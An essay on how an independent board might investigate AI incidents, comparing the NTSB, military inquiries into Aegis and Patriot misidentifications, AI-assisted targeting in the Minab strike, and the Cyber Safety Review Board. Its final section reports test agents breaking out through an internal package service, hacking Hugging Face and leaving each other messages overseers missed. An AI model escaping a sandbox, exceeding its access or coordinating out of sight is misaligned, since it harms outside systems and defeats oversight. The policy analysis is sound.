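Under the text, now section 1131(a)(2)(B) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Attorney General consults the NTSB's chair, who has no veto, and decides whether circumstances reasonably indicate that the accident "may have been caused by an intentional criminal act". If so, the Attorney General notifies the NTSB, which must give up investigative priority to the FBI. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* suggests a higher threshold, describing the FBI as taking over once an event "is determined to be a criminal act".

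The rule applies only to suspected intentional crimes. If prosecutors suspect only that a maintenance company was careless, the NTSB keeps priority, although the prosecutors can still run their own investigation. If a federal police agency suspects an intentional crime and the Attorney General hasn't acted, the NTSB stays in the lead but must help preserve the evidence.

Even after a handover, the NTSB may continue its own investigation, and other agencies have no say in its finding of probable cause. The agencies must also share appropriate information in good time. In practice, the right to continue may have little effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NTSB gave the FBI technical help, but the FBI controlled the resulting material and the NTSB published no accident report of its own. Little was lost in that case, because it was largely clear why the aircraft had crashed.

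The rule for who leads when a crime is suspected would probably have put the FBI in charge of the TWA 800 investigation from the first week, which is roughly what happened without it. But the rule includes no procedure for returning priority to the NTSB when the suspicion fades, which was arguably the bigger problem in that investigation.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB led the investigation because federal law puts it in charge of investigating any accident that involves both military and civil aircraft, and the military takes part. If two Army helicopters had collided, the Army would have investigated and decided for itself what safety information to pass on.

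The NTSB got a good deal of access to the Army. It recovered the helicopter's flight recorder, and tests on Black Hawks from the same battalion found altimeters reading 80 to 130 feet too low. Army officials also answered its questions at a three-day public hearing. But this was a fairly easy test of a civilian board's access to the military, because the helicopter was on a training flight and the Army had little reason to keep the details secret.

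The NTSB's independence from the Department of Transportation probably mattered as much. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB reported that data available to the FAA showed more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near the airport since October 2021. It called for banning helicopters from part of the route whenever certain runways were in use. An investigator who worked for the department would have found it harder to publish those findings and that recommendation.

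The final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and it fell to Congress to act on them. In December 2025, before the report came out, Congress had passed a defence bill with a clause on military flights near Washington that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had publicly opposed as unsafe. Congress then considered two competing bills in response to the crash. The Senate's ROTOR Act would implement an old NTSB recommendation on ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft are broadcasting. The House's ALERT Act was broader, and by late March 2026 its sponsors had revised it after several weeks of talks with the NTSB. In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the NTSB judged that the new text would address its recommendations by requiring action from the transportation and defence departments and the FAA. The two chambers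 still had to reconcile their bills.

The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee had joined those talks. So although a civilian board could investigate the Army and publish its findings, the politicians who oversee the military had a say in what the Army would have to do in response.

### How far the model carries over to AI

Much of the NTSB's procedure would suit an AI board, but the rule for handing cases to the FBI would need rewriting.

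The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, and airlines know which events they have to report. An AI board would need a binding law with something like the October guidance's definition of a control incident and some threshold of seriousness, because otherwise companies would decide which incidents to report.

Airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the wreckage usually stays where it falls. After an AI incident, the only evidence may be on the developer's servers, where an automatic deletion setting could destroy it overnight. However, investigators can copy logs but not wreckage. If the FBI and a safety board each received an identical copy of the logs on the first day, they would have less reason to repeat the fight over the Calverton hangar. Copying model weights is riskier because each copy gives someone another chance to steal them, so a board might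 have to examine the model on the company's machines, with its own staff watching.

The party system would need more outsiders for AI incidents. An airline, an engine maker and a union can check each other's claims, but a single AI developer may have built the model, run the agent and kept all the records. The owner of the system that the agent broke into and an independent evaluator should both be parties. Companies that follow Green's advice and put lawyers in charge would probably resist the NTSB's ban on lawyers, but the ban would be worth defending so that witnesses speak candidly.

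If a report on an AI model takes nineteen months, the developer may have replaced the model by then. The NTSB's early warning about helicopters shows that a board can publish urgent recommendations within weeks and the full explanation later, which an AI board would have to do routinely.

The NTSB generally has no authority over accidents that involve only military aircraft. An AI incident board with the same limits couldn't investigate a defence ministry's agent that damaged only the ministry's own network. It could investigate if the agent reached a civilian system, as the NTSB did when a military helicopter hit an airliner.

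The handover rule is the hardest to apply to AI incidents because it depends on intent. An agent that strays by itself may plan a break-in carefully and hide its tracks, which looks intentional, but prosecutors can't charge software with a crime. Investigators can seldom rule out on the first day that someone secretly commanded the agent, so an Attorney General could say that almost any break-in by an agent "may" have been an intentional criminal act. The FBI would then lead ordinary investigations under a rule meant for exceptional cases.

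A version for AI could require the Attorney General to identify some evidence that a person directed the agent. It could also return priority to the civilian board after, for example, 30 days unless the Attorney General renewed the finding in writing. Renewal would have to be possible because evidence of a patient attacker might not appear within a month, but the FBI would need to give a reason for staying in charge. In the TWA case, the FBI would have had to explain by the end of 1996 why it still suspected a bomb.

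## Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns: the military investigating its own automated weapons

The NTSB could investigate the Army after the 2025 collision near Washington, but armed forces usually investigate their own actions in combat abroad, even when they have killed civilians. They have investigated their own automated weapons since at least the 1980s, so their record is probably the best guide to how a security agency would investigate its own AI system.

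On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and civil and military aircraft shared the Bandar Abbas airport.

### What the Aegis system showed and what the crew believed

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once, but the crew had to work out what kind they were. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what happened from the ship's data tapes.

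The tapes show an ordinary flight, with the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its air corridor, about three nautical miles from the centreline, and Aegis recorded only one identification code from it, on the channel that civil aircraft use.

The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. The mistake began with a separate device for reading identification codes. A sailor selected the airliner on it at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the device kept picking up signals from around the airport instead of following the aircraft. It briefly picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to F-14s, and the sailor announced a possible F-14. Fogarty thought the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually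 far.

The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the consoles. In the last half-minute or so before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. Rogers was watching large displays that couldn't show altitude in real time. When another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

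Navy medical staff suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Another crew member clearly remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that it was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

### Two inquiries into the same shooting

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, appointed Fogarty to investigate on the day of the shooting. Fogarty was the command's director of policy and plans, and the admiral in charge of its Gulf task force had agreed to the engagement. Fogarty's team reached Bahrain two days later, interviewed the crews on their ships, held a week of formal hearings and reported on 28 July. The Navy's weapons laboratory in Virginia analysed the tapes. Fogarty had no access to Iranian witnesses, the wreckage,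 the flight recorders or the passenger list.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, opened an inquiry after Iran complained to the ICAO Council. Unlike Fogarty, ICAO could approach both governments, but it could not compel either to produce witnesses or records. Its account of what happened inside the Vincennes depended largely on what the Americans chose to provide.

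The ICAO and Fogarty inquiries agreed on a good deal. ICAO concluded that the crew of the Vincennes had taken the airliner for a hostile military aircraft. According to *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), ICAO found the airliner's crew properly qualified and said they either weren't monitoring the emergency radio frequency or didn't realise the ship's warnings were meant for them. Fogarty also thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the frequency, and criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they addressed. ICAO gave more attention to what the warships lacked, including radios that could follow civil air traffic control.

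Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But he also recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large displays and making the identification device follow the selected aircraft. Although his verdict clears the radar and the computers, the system as a whole is harder to clear, because the people using it couldn't easily see the aircraft's altitude, which would have shown them their mistake.

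He found nobody in the Navy negligent or culpable and recommended no discipline. Crist disagreed about the air-defence adviser and issued him a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed.

Crowe was a poor choice to review the investigation because he had given the public the first account of the shooting, in which the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted all of this. Crowe's review accepted the corrected facts but gave Iran the principal responsibility for the deaths, whereas Fogarty thought Iran shared responsibility. Crowe also called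 the airliner's failure to answer the warnings "significantly negligent". He doubted that the false reports of a descent had settled the captain's decision, though Crist thought they might have been pivotal.

Before publishing the report, the Pentagon deleted most of the names, some of the intelligence and nearly all of the rules of engagement, which tell a captain when he may fire. Readers therefore can't check Fogarty's finding that Rogers followed the rules. The public version also didn't settle where the ship had been. The Vincennes's crew had radioed the airliner that the ship was in international waters, but in 1992 Crowe acknowledged on American television that it had been inside Iranian waters when it fired.

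### From self-defence to a settlement

The American government first presented the shooting as self-defence in combat. John Buche, a State Department official who dealt with ICAO, recalls in the ADST oral history *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that Washington was in "full damage-control mode". When the Pentagon released its report, the White House issued a statement blaming the accident ultimately on the war between Iran and Iraq (Reagan Library, 1988).

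President Reagan had also offered money to the victims' families. A government legal opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, explains that the offer was *ex gratia*, meaning that the United States would pay for humanitarian reasons without accepting a legal duty to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that some members of Congress threatened to block the payments.

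When Iran sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in May 1989, its written case concerned the destruction of a civilian aircraft in Iranian airspace and gave much less weight to the gunboats and the captain's four minutes. The court had planned to hear the parties in September 1994, but that August they told it they were negotiating and asked for a postponement, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016).

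Iran and the United States settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the airliner case. The other $70 million settled unrelated claims at a tribunal that the two countries had set up after the 1979 hostage crisis. The award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) shows that part of the total was already in accounts connected with those older disputes. The families of Iranian victims were to receive $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others.

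The United States expressed deep regret for the loss of life but did not admit legal liability. The International Court of Justice (1996) then removed the case from its list without ruling on it. Negotiation got money to the families after more than seven years in which arguments about self-defence had not. But because the case was settled, no court ever tested Fogarty's findings against Iran's evidence.

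### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes overrode good data from their machine. Fifteen years later, crews operating the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, made the opposite mistake by trusting bad data from theirs. Patriot tracks incoming objects and classifies them by how they fly. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

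A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004. The board found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. They covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had included little on false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

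Identification had also failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. Friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio query, but the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery hadn't loaded one of the codes it could have used to check. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than other units.

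The US Defense Science Board, a panel of mostly outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and released a short unclassified summary in January 2005. It credited Patriot with engaging all nine ballistic missiles it faced. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, with some 60 Patriot units watching, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. The panel found that the coded identification system had performed badly, as in earlier exercises, that Patriot units were poorly connected to the rest of the air-defence network, and that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. It wanted operators to have more control over what Patriot did.

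Both reviews covered much more than the actions of the console operators. The British board answered to the service that had lost the aircraft, and most members of the American panel had no Army careers to protect. That may be why the board and the panel were readier than Fogarty's superiors to treat trained behaviour as a fault in the system. Fogarty also produced his report in under a month, while the American panel had well over a year.

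### Why armed forces hold two inquiries

After many accidents, the U.S. military services hold two separate inquiries. In the Air Force, a safety board investigates first. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what those witnesses say to discipline them. The board's analysis and the protected statements stay inside the military. An accident investigation board then receives the wreckage, recordings and other factual evidence, interviews the witnesses again, and writes a report for the families, the public and the lawyers.

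The services want a confidential safety inquiry because a mechanic who fears a court martial may not admit he forgot a bolt. They need a second inquiry to hold people to account, and because families are unlikely to accept an entirely secret answer. The Supreme Court protected the confidentiality of safety inquiries in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), ruling that a manufacturer couldn't use freedom of information law to obtain confidential statements made to Air Force safety investigators.

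The weakness of writing separate secret and public reports is that outsiders see only the less candid one. If investigators blame a commander in the secret report and the weather in the public one, nobody outside the military can tell. An AI board could reduce this problem by promising confidentiality only for what people tell it, leaving logs and test records open to challenge.

Fogarty conducted his inquiry under the Navy's legal manual rather than as a confidential safety investigation. He designated four officers as parties, including Rogers and the task force commander, which entitled them to lawyers. A command inquiry of this kind also usually follows a combat strike that kills civilians, so the separation between learning and blame that the services value after a crash is often missing in the cases outsiders most want explained.

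### The case for letting the military investigate

Military investigators can start work sooner than civilian ones, who have to ask for permission first. Navy analysts had the tapes from the Vincennes within three days, and Fogarty's team could board the ships and interview the crews at once. The investigators also knew the equipment. They needed that knowledge to work out that one device had been receiving signals from an airport when its operator thought they came from an aircraft.

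Some of the secrecy is justified. A full description of how Patriot recognises a missile would help an enemy disguise its missiles. A civilian investigator can hold a security clearance, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. During a war, the military may also use the same weapon again the next day.

The Vincennes investigation supports this case on fact-finding and gives it much less support on assigning responsibility. Within weeks, Fogarty published findings that embarrassed the country's most senior officer. But the command that had approved the shot chose Fogarty, and the officer he had contradicted reviewed his work. A sensible division would have the military collect and analyse the evidence and someone outside the chain of command judge what it means, provided the military hands the evidence over.

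### The Minab school strike and the missing report

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher, such as the 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

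Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls it independent, but Cooper's command carried out the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who fired the missiles. A preliminary review had already found the United States responsible. Members of Congress say the investigators reportedly submitted their work in April, according to Egypt Independent (2026).

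The Pentagon has published none of it. In October its officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report doesn't appear to have come out in the weeks since. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

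Without the report, the role of AI is only partly established. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials have said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Their statements describe the whole campaign and don't show that Maven selected the school.

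Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the investigation said that staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The underlying error was older. The military had listed the site as a compound years earlier, although satellite images showed changes going back nearly a decade.

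Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir denies its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in it. After the strike, the company built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target. Such a check was therefore possible, though this doesn't establish that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

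Three other sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn that the intelligence was old, but that officials ignored the warnings to save time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts may concern different software or different staff. Better software would be part of the remedy if the system gave no warning, but would do little if officials ignored its warnings. Investigators with the platform's logs could probably determine quickly which happened, and may already have done so.

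Outsiders have had to reach their conclusions without those logs. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. After the UN Human Rights Council received the mission's report, the White House said the council had achieved nothing for human rights.

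A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft also seeks to compel its release. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline by keeping the investigation open. It still describes the investigation as ongoing, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for months.

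## The US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

The Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed major computer incidents for the US government from February 2022 until January 2025. It was the closest the United States has come to having a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for software. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its members came from both government and industry. It was meant to combine a security department's access to secret information with an accident board's practice of publishing its findings.

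### A board created by executive order

In May 2021, President Biden ordered DHS to set up the board, five months after the government learned that Russian intelligence had entered federal agencies through software updates from SolarWinds. Under Executive Order 14028 (Federal Register, 2021), the board would review significant cyber incidents, as defined in PPD-41, including how government agencies had responded. The Pentagon, the Justice Department, CISA, the NSA and the FBI each got a seat, alongside people from private companies. One of the board's two leaders had to come from government and the other from industry.

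The secretary of homeland security decided which kinds of company had seats on the board, passed its advice to the president and chose every two years whether to keep it going. The board could investigate only cases assigned by the president, the secretary or the director of CISA, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) exempted the board from the law that generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public.

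The board started with 15 members, as ITPro's *DHS establishes the nation’s first Cyber Safety Review Board* reported, and Robert Silvers, the DHS under secretary for policy, chaired it. Members kept their ordinary jobs. They had some staff but no full-time investigators like the NTSB's, and no subpoena power. *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps* (Friedman, 2023) reported that in April 2023 Silvers was publicly arguing for a law that would make the board permanent and let it issue subpoenas. Congress did not pass such a law.

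Part-time members from industry bring conflicts of interest. CISA's *CSRB FAQs* (2024) says that members had to step aside from any review of their employer's products or a competitor's, and that career ethics lawyers at DHS approved these decisions. Heather Adkins of Google, who had presented the board's work alongside Silvers in 2023, doesn't appear among the 12 members who reviewed Microsoft, presumably because the two companies compete.

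The rule is sensible, but it removes some of the people who best understand the technology. This problem would be worse for an AI board, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and they all compete with each other.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first review, published in July 2022, concerned Log4j, free software that programmers around the world had built into their products. A flaw in it let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The board warned that vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. The second review, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. The group had broken into large companies by fairly simple means, such as taking over employees' phone numbers. The board urged companies to stop relying on login codes sent by text message.

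Companies and outside experts gave evidence for both reviews voluntarily, and companies were free to ignore the board's advice. Neither review tested whether the board would stand up to a powerful company, because one concerned Log4j, software that volunteers maintain, and the other concerned Lapsus$, a criminal hacking group.

### The Microsoft review

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government and counts 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

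Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's email service by forging tokens, which work as digital passes. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and the mail server admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own tokens.

Two of Microsoft's mistakes made this much worse. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether, after a major outage linked to its manual process for replacing them. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on the service.

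Microsoft missed the intrusion, but the State Department detected it because its security staff had written an alert based on a log of who was opening which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence, and when it asked about earlier activity in its accounts, Microsoft could provide only part of the record.

The secretary of homeland security assigned the case to the board in August 2023, and the report is dated 20 March 2024, about seven months later. The NTSB's major aviation reports take an average of 19 months. The board took evidence from 20 organisations, including the hacked departments, the FBI, the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft.

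The board also questioned Google, Amazon and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft in cloud computing and had an incentive to explain how they protected their own keys better. Their evidence let the board show that each safeguard it recommended was already in use by at least one large provider, which made it hard to argue that the safeguards were impractical.

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It based this on a series of avoidable errors, the company's failure to detect the theft, and how Microsoft publicly described the incident.

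In September 2023 Microsoft said in a blog post that it had finished its technical investigation and that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left the post unchanged, and at one stage told the board that the errors were "not material".

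When the board asked in writing about correcting the post, Microsoft replied that describing how it was considering the correction would disclose privileged communications with its lawyers. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the report.

The board considered the error serious because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw had no reason to look for another. It had no power to order a correction but got one. Its members could keep asking, and Microsoft knew they would soon publish their report.

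Investigators never learned how Storm-0558 got the key. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still working through the 46 hypotheses it had drawn up, but it hadn't kept the logs that might have shown which one was correct.

The report contains 25 recommendations. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a security plan with deadlines, and suggested that the company consider putting new features aside until it had made substantial improvements. It also wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs, and CISA to publish each year which providers had adopted the safeguards.

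Microsoft had started to change before the report appeared. It announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, the same month it began giving evidence. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a board member who took part in the review, credited the company with significant effort to improve its basic security. In May 2024 Microsoft said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to security, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The pay rule and the testimony look like responses to the board. The earlier changes are harder to attribute, because Microsoft was also facing angry customers in the US government.

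Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called the board's report a "well-earned rebuke" and said the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. The report is the best evidence that a board without legal powers can publicly criticise one of the government's most important suppliers.

### Why the board never reviewed SolarWinds

Biden's order required the board's first review to cover the events of December 2020, meaning SolarWinds, and to produce recommendations within 90 days. The board began with Log4j instead. CISA says the White House and DHS decided that Log4j was the most important first use of the board's expertise. That is a fair reason for postponing SolarWinds, since companies were still racing to fix Log4j when the board first met, but it doesn't explain why the board then moved on to Lapsus$ and Microsoft. Silvers later said the reason was that others had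 already studied SolarWinds closely.

ProPublica suggested that a full public account would have been devastating to Microsoft, because the company had long known about a flaw connected with the attack and had refused to fix it. That is a good reason to want the review, but it doesn't show that anybody blocked it to protect Microsoft, and the same board later criticised Microsoft severely over the 2023 intrusion. It is equally plausible that the review didn't happen because it would have embarrassed the government too. The Russians had spent months inside federal networks, including those of DHS, and the board would have had to ask why CISA and the NSA missed them.

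Wheeler, in *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, called the Log4j report clear and helpful but argued that the board could learn more from bigger incidents, including old ones. By then, nobody outside the government could make the board investigate them. A court is unlikely to enforce an instruction in an executive order against the president who issued it. The NTSB, by contrast, cannot skip an air accident because investigating it would be awkward.

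### The dismissals of January 2025

Late in 2024 the board began reviewing intrusions into nine American telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of DHS advisory committees.

He said in his memo that the aim was to eliminate "the misuse of resources" and make sure that DHS's activities prioritised national security. Three people familiar with the decision described it as part of a drive to cut costs, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). A panel of part-time members probably cost little, and stopping an inquiry into Chinese espionage is hard to reconcile with prioritising national security.

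Bellovin (2025), a computer scientist who had worked with two other DHS committees, wrote in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* that he thought the dismissals were "based solely on politics" and would produce committees that told the president what he wanted to hear. But there is little sign that Huffman was targeting the Salt Typhoon review. He dismissed every committee at once, and TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that his memo didn't mention this board by name. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that members were welcome to reapply.

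Four Democratic senators wrote in May 2025 that the inquiry had been "effectively terminated" on the day of the memo, and the board never published any findings on Salt Typhoon.

Some Republicans wanted changes before DHS appointed new members. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked for a review of the board's structure and complained that it had no way to hold members with conflicts of interest accountable. He also said the process for choosing incidents "appears non-existent", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*. The history of SolarWinds partly supports his criticism of that process.

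In late November 2026 the board still had no members. That month Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the FAA halted departures nationwide, and the NSA's classified internal network went down. Officials found no sign of an attack in any of the three cases. Hanson reports that Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage, and that the FAA was investigating alongside the contractor whose new router may have caused the problem. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called such explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate, and wished for an independent board to check them.

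The Cyber Safety Review Board's remit included accidents, but all three of its completed reviews concerned hackers or a flaw that hackers could use. It therefore might not have investigated an AI agent that went wrong without a hacker's involvement, which has more in common with a router fault than with a hack such as Storm-0558's. Members of Congress have introduced two bills to create a successor that would cover AI, and both will lapse if they don't pass by 3 January 2027.

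### Would a law, subpoenas or more distance have helped?

A law establishing the board would have helped most. Huffman could dismiss all the board's members with a memo because it existed only by executive order and they had no protected terms. Eleven months earlier, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) had argued that only a body insulated from both markets and changes of government could take a long-term view. Congress could also have required the board to review certain incidents, which would have made SolarWinds much harder to skip. A law would have made closing the board harder but not impossible, since an administration can still leave seats vacant or cut a budget.

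The case for subpoenas is weaker than it first appears. They matter when a company refuses to cooperate, but Microsoft answered the board's questions, and the Salt Typhoon review ended before anyone could report how fully the telephone companies had cooperated. A subpoena also can't produce logs that a company never kept, and it usually can't obtain privileged conversations with lawyers.

Microsoft admitted its error to the board four months before admitting it to the public, and defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that a company under compulsion might have volunteered less. But Microsoft wasn't entirely free to refuse to cooperate, because the reviewers included the Pentagon's chief information officer and the official in charge of information security across the civilian government. Few suppliers would want to stonewall such customers. An AI developer with large federal contracts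 would probably feel the same pressure, but a foreign company that gives its model away wouldn't.

Garbarino had a strong argument for opposing subpoena power while concerns about conflicts of interest persisted. Subpoenas would have let people with industry jobs demand confidential records from other companies. Recusal reduces that risk, but full-time investigators with no other employer would remove most of it. A new board should therefore hire its own staff before it asks for subpoena power, or at least at the same time.

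The board showed that a body inside a security department can examine that department's partners, as it did with Microsoft. It was much less well placed to examine the government. CISA, the FBI and the NSA all gave evidence to the Microsoft review, and each also had a representative among the 12 reviewers, eight of whom were federal officials. The board asked the government to notify victims better and to tighten its standards for cloud services, but it found no serious fault in how the three agencies had responded. That may well be fair, since most of the failures were Microsoft's, but readers have to trust a panel that included the agencies concerned. A similar board for AI could probably investigate an accident at a developer, but it would be a poor choice for an accident like AISI's, where the government was running the test.

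## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: an investigation by researchers the company invited

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no members in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI chose the outside reviewers itself, inviting two non-profits: METR, which AISI also turned to after an incident of its own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report describes the agents' behaviour in great detail but covers very little of what OpenAI's staff did.

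### The attack and how OpenAI traced it to its own agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it runs such tests with some safeguards off to measure a model's full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

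Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an outside party had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. By 20 July the two companies could tell they were probably investigating the same incident.

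OpenAI (2026) told the public about the breach on 21 July. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package service, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July heavy use by the agents caused an outage of the service. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline, repaired it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the evening of 8 July.

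OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time.

### Three reviewers, six days

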